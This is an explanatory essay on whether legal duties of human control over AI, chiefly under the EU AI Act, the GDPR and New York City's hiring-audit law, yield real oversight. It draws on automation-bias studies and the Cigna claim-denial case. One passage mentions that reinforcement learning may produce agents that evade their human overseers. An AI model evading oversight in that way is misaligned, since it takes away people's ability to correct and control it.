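# Whether legal requirements for human control of AI hold under competition, diffusion and optimisation pressure

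## What human-control rules require, and what it means to enforce them

A human-control requirement is a legal or policy duty to have a person decide, approve, supervise, override or be able to stop what an AI system does. Such duties appear in data protection law, product safety law, police law and military policy. People who study these duties disagree about how much control they produce once a system is in use, partly because different duties get treated as one.

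Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job and uses software to read the CVs and rank the applicants. A recruiter looks at the top thirty, picks eight to interview, and leaves the software to send rejections to everyone else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists CV screening, ranking, interview scheduling and rejection emails among the common tasks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. The paper classes such a tool as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, meaning that the Act lists its use as dangerous to health, safety or rights. The recruiter must therefore be able to overrule the ranking. But if the software has misread the CV of the applicant in 212th place, the recruiter will never see the mistake. Whether anyone has broken a rule then depends on what kind of control the rule requires.

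### Four kinds of requirement

The most demanding kind of rule requires a person to make the decision, and police in the EU work under one. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, reproduced in *Chapter II Principles* (2020), requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect that person. A state may authorise exceptions by law, with safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention. Without an exception, software may inform such a decision, but an officer must make it.

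Other rules require approval, meaning a person must confirm the system's result before anyone acts on it. The AI Act, for example, requires two people to separately confirm a match made by a system that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

Under a rule of supervision and override, the system runs by default while a person watches and can disregard or reverse an output that looks wrong. Most of Article 14 of the AI Act works like this, and it is the rule that would apply to the hiring software.

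Finally, a rule may require that someone be able to stop the system altogether. Article 14 includes a "stop" button or equivalent, and lawmakers have proposed bills that would create a shutdown duty, requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop an AI system.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approval and override differ in kind, although they are adjacent steps on a well-known engineering scale of automation: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. A person who must approve is a "gate", because the process yields no decision without them. A person with a veto is a "switch", able to redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. The difference matters most when the person is busy or absent, because nothing happens without a gate's approval, while the output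 takes effect if a switch does not step in. In the hiring example, the recruiter is a gate for interviews, since nobody gets one unless the recruiter picks them, and at best a switch for rejections.

Timing also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish overseers who watch in real time from those who review decisions afterwards and those who set limits beforehand. A recruiter who reads the rejection list before the emails go out can still reverse the rejection of the applicant in 212th place. An auditor who samples last month's rejections can only improve next month's decisions. A manager who tells the software never to reject anyone with a required licence shapes every future decision without looking at any of them. All three could be called human oversight, but only the recruiter can change a particular applicant's result before it takes effect.

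### Article 14 of the AI Act, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Act splits the work of human control between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its professional activity, here the employer. Article 14 concerns how providers design high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments to the Act.

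Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", although what the duty requires depends heavily on that word. Baum and Laux propose defining an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to intervene, in order to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define when there is no ground truth for what is safe enough.

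Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from the system's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A recruiter who never reads past the thirtieth name in a ranking could be seen as misusing it in a foreseeable way or as using it as intended.

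Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A hiring product might come with a screen that shows why each applicant got their score, or with instructions for the employer to have someone check a sample of rejections.

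The fourth paragraph is the most specific. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies and unexpected performance (a recruiter might need to know that the software handles career breaks badly);
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
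- interpret the output correctly, for instance by telling whether a low score means a poor match or missing information;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must make these abilities possible, but the paragraph does not require an overseer to use them or to catch a set share of wrong outputs. For automation bias, the provider must enable people to stay aware of the tendency but does not have to ensure that they resist it.

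Paragraph 5 adds the two-person check for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, and how much the check protects people there will depend heavily on what national legislatures decide.

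### What the deployer must do under Article 26

A provider can supply an override button, but the employer decides who uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Read naturally, authority means that the recruiter can put the applicant in 212th place on the interview list without getting into trouble, and support would include enough time to look at the application. The Act gives no figures for either. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

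Article 26 also contains other duties that bear on control. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. The organisation, as well as the person overseeing the system, therefore has the power to stop it. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them.

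Documentation of human oversight can be thin. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that teams required to document oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not what that person knows, what they may overturn, or how often they have overturned anything.

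Choosing whom to assign is also difficult. The obvious overseer of a hiring tool is the recruiter who uses it, who is already part of the process. Baum and Laux warn that a person who runs a process may lack the distance needed to supervise it, though they do not think involvement disqualifies anyone. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, who looks at patterns across many decisions, or designing the software to flag disagreements between the operator and an independent benchmark. Article 26 neither requires nor prohibits these remedies.

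The Act also requires some deployers to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe their human oversight measures in that assessment. Article 27, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a tool to rank CVs.

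The deployer duties do not bind the employer yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, after a postponement, and to high-risk AI in products under existing safety legislation from 2 August 2028.

### How Article 22 of the GDPR differs

An older rule already covers the same recruiter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still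 let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 applies to a company when no human takes part in the decision, and the remedy is largely to add one. Article 14 applies because of what the company uses the system for, whether or not a human takes part, and it requires the provider to make human oversight effective. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, on its wording, depends on whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a perfunctory gate can satisfy it. A well-run switch, the override under Article 14, may therefore protect people better than the direct human involvement that Article 22 appears to call for.

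The EU's Court of Justice has begun to rule on how broadly to interpret "solely". The United Kingdom defines the term in its own version of the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* gives the wording, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The EU text does not use the word "meaningful". Under the UK test, a recruiter who clicks through the software's rejections without reading them might not count as meaningful human involvement.

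The EU text may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that, in the view of the digital rights network EDRi, would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. In *Beyond Simplification* (2026), EDRi objects especially to a new necessity test that would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. Member states seem to have had doubts too, since their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments settled their negotiating position in October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The 2016 wording stands until the governments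 and Parliament agree.

### Who has to comply

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, in Eduverse's text, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer who buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank CVs plausibly does the last of these. The employer would then have all of a provider's obligations, including the design duties in Article 14, even though it did not build the product.

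The original supplier must normally provide documentation, describe known failures and give technical access. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use might therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

Many such products are built on another company's general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and be built into other firms' products. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on someone else's model, the two are regulated separately. The model falls under one chapter of the Act, with duties for the company that made it. The hiring agent falls under another, with duties for its own provider and for the employer. Article 14's human oversight requirement applies to the agent. The model's maker does not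 have to ensure that a recruiter can overrule a ranking, but it must agree in writing with the agent's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

The Act places no deployer duties on individuals who use AI in purely personal, non-professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also reproduces the exemption for systems released under free and open-source licences, which does not apply if someone puts the system on the market or into service as a high-risk system.

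### From self-assessment to a fine

Enforcement begins before a high-risk system is sold, when its provider must carry out a conformity assessment. Providers of hiring software do this themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* page calls the procedure "internal control" and notes that it requires no "notified body", the Act's term for an authorised outside assessor. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which is also used on toys and machinery.

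Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a softer body of technical standards. Private organisations write those standards, and providers will rely on the standards to learn what "effectively overseen" means in engineering terms. Nannini and colleagues found that in early 2026 the draft standard covering human oversight had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment.

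Later, a national market surveillance authority, the public body that polices product rules, can demand that a provider show that its system conforms. It may act on its own inspection, on a deployer's report of a serious incident, or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to correct the system or take it off the market. The benefit to the rejected applicant is less clear. Kaminski and Selbst stress that the Act contains no individual right of redress, whereas under the GDPR a person can complain to a data protection authority and sue that authority if dissatisfied.

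artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets the maximum fine for providers and deployers who breach their duties at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a software company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion, the maximum is therefore EUR 300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, and since the 2026 amendments for somewhat larger "small mid-caps" too, the lower of the two figures applies, so a start-up with a turnover of EUR 10 million risks at most EUR 300,000. Article 14 is not on the list of finable breaches, but a provider that breaches it can still be fined under Article 16, which obliges providers to make their systems comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public bodies, such as police forces and welfare agencies, can be fined.

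### The enforcement gap as a chain of four conditions

The enforcement gap is the difference between the human control a rule requires and the control people have in practice. A legal duty can close this gap only if four conditions are all met.

The law must cover the system. Here, the ranking tool has to count as high-risk and some organisation within the law's reach has to count as its provider or deployer.

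To enforce these rules, someone must be able to detect a breach. An inspector who visits an employer will find a named overseer and six months of logs, and must use these to work out whether anyone was really supervising the AI.

A company that thinks only about money complies when the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. This means p × F must be greater than G, where p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine and G is the gain. With invented figures, if dropping human review saves EUR 2 million and the fine would be EUR 15 million, the company complies only when the chance of detection exceeds about 13%. An order to withdraw the product or damage to the company's reputation would raise the cost of breaking the rule, and a fine far below the legal ceiling would lower it.

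Compliance must also yield real control. An employer might train a recruiter, grant them full authority and document everything, and the recruiter might still approve every bad ranking. This is nominal control, in which a person is assigned to review or supervise but does not change outcomes when the system is wrong. Effective control means the person notices when the system is wrong and can correct or stop it in time. A company can ignore the rule when one of the earlier conditions fails, but when only this one fails, the company obeys the rule and applicants are still no better off.

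Modest weaknesses compound along such a chain. As an illustration, if each condition held in nine cases out of ten, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold together in about two cases out of three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). The chain describes only control that the law brings about. Even without inspections, a company may supervise its systems well for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or of losing customers.

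People who doubt that human-control rules will hold point to three pressures on the chain. Competition makes skipping human review more rewarding when rivals skip it, and may lead governments that fear falling behind to narrow or delay the law itself. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to people and places that the original developer and its regulator do not control. It strains coverage and detection because anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are available to all). Optimisation pressure is the push that training or a set task gives a system towards whatever scores well, whether or not that behaviour was intended. It threatens the last condition because reinforcement learning (training by reward) may produce agents that evade the people overseeing them, as Nannini and colleagues warn.

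## Nominal and effective control: whether a human reviewer changes outcomes

If human-control requirements work by having people catch a system's mistakes, and people often miss those mistakes, then even full compliance by an organisation will often fail to give anyone effective control.

### How much the law relies on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) provides the fullest evidence on the role such rules give people. It examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court decisions about risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely. Green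 found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight these documents describe.

Green argues that the policies have two flaws. People cannot reliably provide the oversight, and the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe to adopt while shifting blame for failures onto front-line staff. In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court relied on the judges' discretion to guard against the score's errors. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, the judge's freedom to ignore it is a weak protection.

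However, the first premise doesn't hold for every rule, because people may want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. An applicant who can explain a career break to a recruiter gains something even if the employer's error rate stays the same. The AI Act also treats oversight as one safeguard among several, and its drafters foresaw that overseers might defer to the machine, so they named automation bias in the text. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that decision. The premise is strongest where a system is lawful to use only because a human is present.

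### Reviewers who defer to the machine

In a laboratory study at Peking University Third Hospital, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in randomised order and with a two-week break between rounds. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these mistakes (45.5%), the clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis, which the researchers counted as automation bias. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's errors beforehand and told them not to rely on it completely. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

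The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes that remained, so it is a poor measure of how often clinicians were misled by bad advice. The study's breakdown of outcomes allows a better estimate. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who could read the scan correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer about one time in four. When the AI was right, they did so less than one time in 200, so ordinary inconsistency explains little of the effect. But clinicians still reached the right answer in about two thirds of the cases that the AI got wrong. The AI alone was about 91% accurate, and clinician and AI together did better than either alone. The experiment is therefore evidence of both automation bias and useful oversight.

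*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong (the match with the knee study's figure is a coincidence). For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Few hospitals would knowingly use a system that is wrong 30% of the time, so these numbers do not carry over directly to practice, but they suggest that an organisation's choice of overseer matters a great deal.

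*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another study, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Outside medicine, Green cites research on police in London, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training helps somewhat, but in the studies Green reviews, automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

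### Reviewers who override at the wrong moments

An employer can reduce deference by choosing reviewers who disagree with the machine more often, but this won't necessarily improve decisions. Judges in several US jurisdictions regularly overrule algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and Green reports that these overrides tend to make outcomes worse. The judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

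The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on the kind of decision that the AI Act regulates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well.

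About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

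Yet the advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Those deciding alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. They absorbed the generic AI's bias even though they constantly overrode it, so an inspector who looked only at how often they disagreed with it would have concluded that humans were firmly in control. Some official guidance encourages treating disagreement as evidence of human control. Green notes that European and British data protection authorities have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often.

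The experiment is an imperfect model of a workplace. The professionals never met the applicants and stood to win only a few euros. In follow-up interviews, some said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well and asked for clearer guidance on when to override, both of which an employer could provide.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

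The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

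More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of person or AI alone by 0.35, a comparison that only 171 of the results allow. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human audits, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

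This is a problem for human-control requirements, because organisations often adopt AI where it outperforms their staff. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the 2024 analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The data do not fully support that inference, because a person who makes a strong system slightly worse may still be part of a process that works better than the old one. The experiments also measure average performance, whereas a law may aim to prevent rare and severe mistakes. A reviewer who slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary cases could be worth having to prevent such mistakes.

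### A worked example: 10,000 decisions

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and human reviewers look at all 10,000. They catch 40% of the wrong decisions, which corrects 200 and leaves 300. They also overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 190 new errors. The total after review is 300 + 190 = 490 errors, compared with 500 before.

So a full human review of 10,000 cases has removed a net ten errors. The log shows 390 overrides, which means the reviewers' control is not purely nominal, but these overrides helped 200 people and harmed 190. If the reviewers had overturned just over 2.1% of the correct decisions instead of 2%, the review would have done more harm than good.

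If the provider then improves the system so that only 250 decisions are wrong, and the reviewers work exactly as before, they correct 100 errors and create 195. That leaves 345 errors, 95 more than the system would have made alone. The number of errors to catch has halved, but a reviewer's wrong overrides depend mostly on the number of correct decisions, which has barely changed.

This sum gives all errors equal weight, though they are seldom equally serious. If a missed error means a patient goes without an operation and a mistaken override costs an insurer a few hundred dollars, the benefit of the 200 corrections could far exceed the harm from the 190 new errors.

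### Reviewers who do not look: health insurers

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna, unlike the reviewers in the example, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. The doctors used a program called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), Cigna used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours. Courthouse News repeats the report that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same rate.

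Nobody can check a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have caught any errors the program made, though these figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. This failure differs from automation bias, in which a radiologist, for example, looks at the scan but defers to the AI. Better training might help that radiologist, but it would do little for a doctor whose employer has arranged the work so that nobody reads the file.

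California law requires an insurer to review such cases individually. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described the legal question as whether an algorithm can do that review or only a human can. Even if a court decides that only a human can, Cigna could answer that a doctor signed off on each denial.

States have since passed more specific rules. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually and to exercise independent medical judgment. Arizona's wording comes closer to requiring effective control, but neither law sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate.

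The courts have moved slowly. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and they allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the company denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". A federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, a stage at which a judge decides only whether claims are plausible. The judge removed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) adds that the judge dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

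Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month shows that the parties were still gathering evidence and had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action. Three years after the patients sued, the court had not decided whether a 1.2-second review satisfies the law.

UnitedHealthcare faces claims similar to those against Cigna. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, describes a proposed class action that accuses the company of using a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients. The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

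### Who takes the blame

When a system with a human reviewer fails, people can easily blame the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green recounts that representatives of all three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

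Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly, so the charge of misplaced blame is stronger in some cases than in others. A detective who has days to check an alibi bears more responsibility than a reviewer who has seconds and sees only a score. The AI Act's fines for oversight failures fall on providers and deployers rather than the individual overseer, though an employer that is fined may still discipline the recruiter.

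Organisations can also benefit from having a reviewer before anything goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when language about a "human in the loop" is used to put a system in the best possible light. They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they consider humanwashing likely.

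### What it would take for oversight to work

Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use one at all. Green would have people decide alone when a decision calls for much individual judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, but would allow the algorithm to make most of the decision when it follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests.

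If people and the algorithm are to share the decision, the agency would need experimental evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm. The experiments would test ordinary volunteers first, then the professionals who will use the system. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and decide whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process, in which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

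Green's proposal for institutional oversight would make the leaders who choose a system responsible for it. It would also show, before anyone relies on a human reviewer, whether that reviewer makes a difference. But Green designed it for public agencies, so it would not cover Cigna or a private employer. Elected bodies can also approve bad systems.

Other researchers think that oversight can work if organisations design it properly, give it enough staff and measure the results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework for doing this, with Baum and Laux among the co-authors. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the mere presence of a reviewer counts for nothing. Their conditions for success can be put as five questions, which the cases above help to illustrate:

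- Does the overseer have the right information? A recruiter who sees only the top thirty applicants knows nothing about the one in 212th place.
- Can the overseer notice the signs of a problem? A doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim cannot, and people who review military targets at speed may struggle too.
- Does the overseer interpret those signs correctly? The radiologists saw the mammograms and still accepted wrong ratings.
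- Is the overseer able and willing to act? In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals said that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.
- Is there a workable way to intervene? If each override takes an hour of paperwork and the employer rewards speed, few people will use it.

Like Baum and Laux, Gaube and colleagues would have one person correct individual outputs and others look for patterns across many decisions. Those looking for patterns can have the system retrained, while compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. An analyst reviewing a year of rejections could notice that hiring software marks down career breaks, which a recruiter might never notice.

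Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a possible gap in responsibility between two designated overseers. These trials showed that people can use the template to find weaknesses, but did not measure whether it reduces errors. They also acknowledge obstacles, including that people struggle to stay alert during long periods of passive monitoring and lose skills when they rely on AI.

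There is some direct evidence that design helps. Green cites studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation and may have other causes.

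Another option is to hide the AI's advice where it is most likely to mislead. The knee-scan researchers estimated that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, found that withholding weak predictions helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but showing all predictions was preferable when the AI was better.

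In the hypothetical example, suppose the organisation sends its reviewers only the 2,000 decisions about which the system is least certain, and these contain 400 of the 500 errors. With five times as long for each case, the reviewers catch 60% of those errors and still overturn 2% of the correct decisions. They fix 240 errors and create 32, which leaves 292 errors instead of 490. The improvement depends on the system being less certain about the decisions it gets wrong, and the reviewers never see the 100 errors about which it was confident.

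An organisation can tell which of these situations it is in only by measuring. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, argues that the law should require organisations to test whether oversight works. A regulator might run such a test by planting known errors among real cases. The test would have shown the organisation in the original example that its 390 overrides had removed ten errors.

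## Scope: how adding a human can take a system outside the law

A regulator can test a system's human oversight only if the law covers that system. Many laws on automated decisions apply only when a machine decides alone, or when its output outweighs all other factors. An organisation can therefore avoid these laws' duties by adding a person to the process, or by saying that someone already involved makes the decision.

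That person does not have to catch any errors for this to work. The recruiter in the hiring example looks at 30 of 400 applicants, and the software rejects most of the others by itself. If the employer has the recruiter click "confirm" on a list of the other 370, the same people are rejected, but the employer can now argue that a human rejected them.

Lawmakers have to limit which tools a law covers, because a law that covered every tool with any influence on a decision would include a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by date. There is also less reason for special rules on automated decisions if a person really weighs the evidence. But outsiders can rarely observe how much weight the person gives to a score in practice.

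### New York City's definition

A well-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023. The law regulates software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion, but it does not require human control. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

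The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the city's rules on what this phrase means. A tool qualifies if the employer does any one of the following:

- relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking;
- weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion;
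- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from human judgment or other factors.

A tool may therefore fall outside the law if a human's opinion officially counts for as much as the tool's score, but a human's presence alone is not enough. Suppose an employer has each applicant marked out of ten by software, by a recruiter who reads the CV and by a manager who reads the cover letter. The law applies if the software's mark counts for 40% of the total and the others for 30% each. It does not apply if each mark counts for a third and nobody uses the software to overrule the others.

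Scores with equal weights can still have unequal influence. If the recruiter and the manager give everyone a seven or an eight while the software's marks range from one to ten, an applicant who leads another by more than two points in the software's marks will also finish ahead overall. The software would largely determine the ranking without counting as a covered tool.

*Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its internal process. The law could therefore protect an applicant at one company but not at the other. There is no formal way under the law to challenge an employer's conclusion that its tool is out of scope.

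### Eighteen bias audits among 391 employers

For the same study, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for signs that 391 employers were complying. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Eighteen employers had posted bias audits, 13 had posted notices about their tools, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

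Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Eighteen out of 391 is under 5%, but this is not a compliance rate, because only some of the reasons an employer might have no audit on its website involve breaking the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have decided that its staff play a large enough part in hiring to put its tool outside the law's scope. Or it might have an audit that it prefers not to publish.

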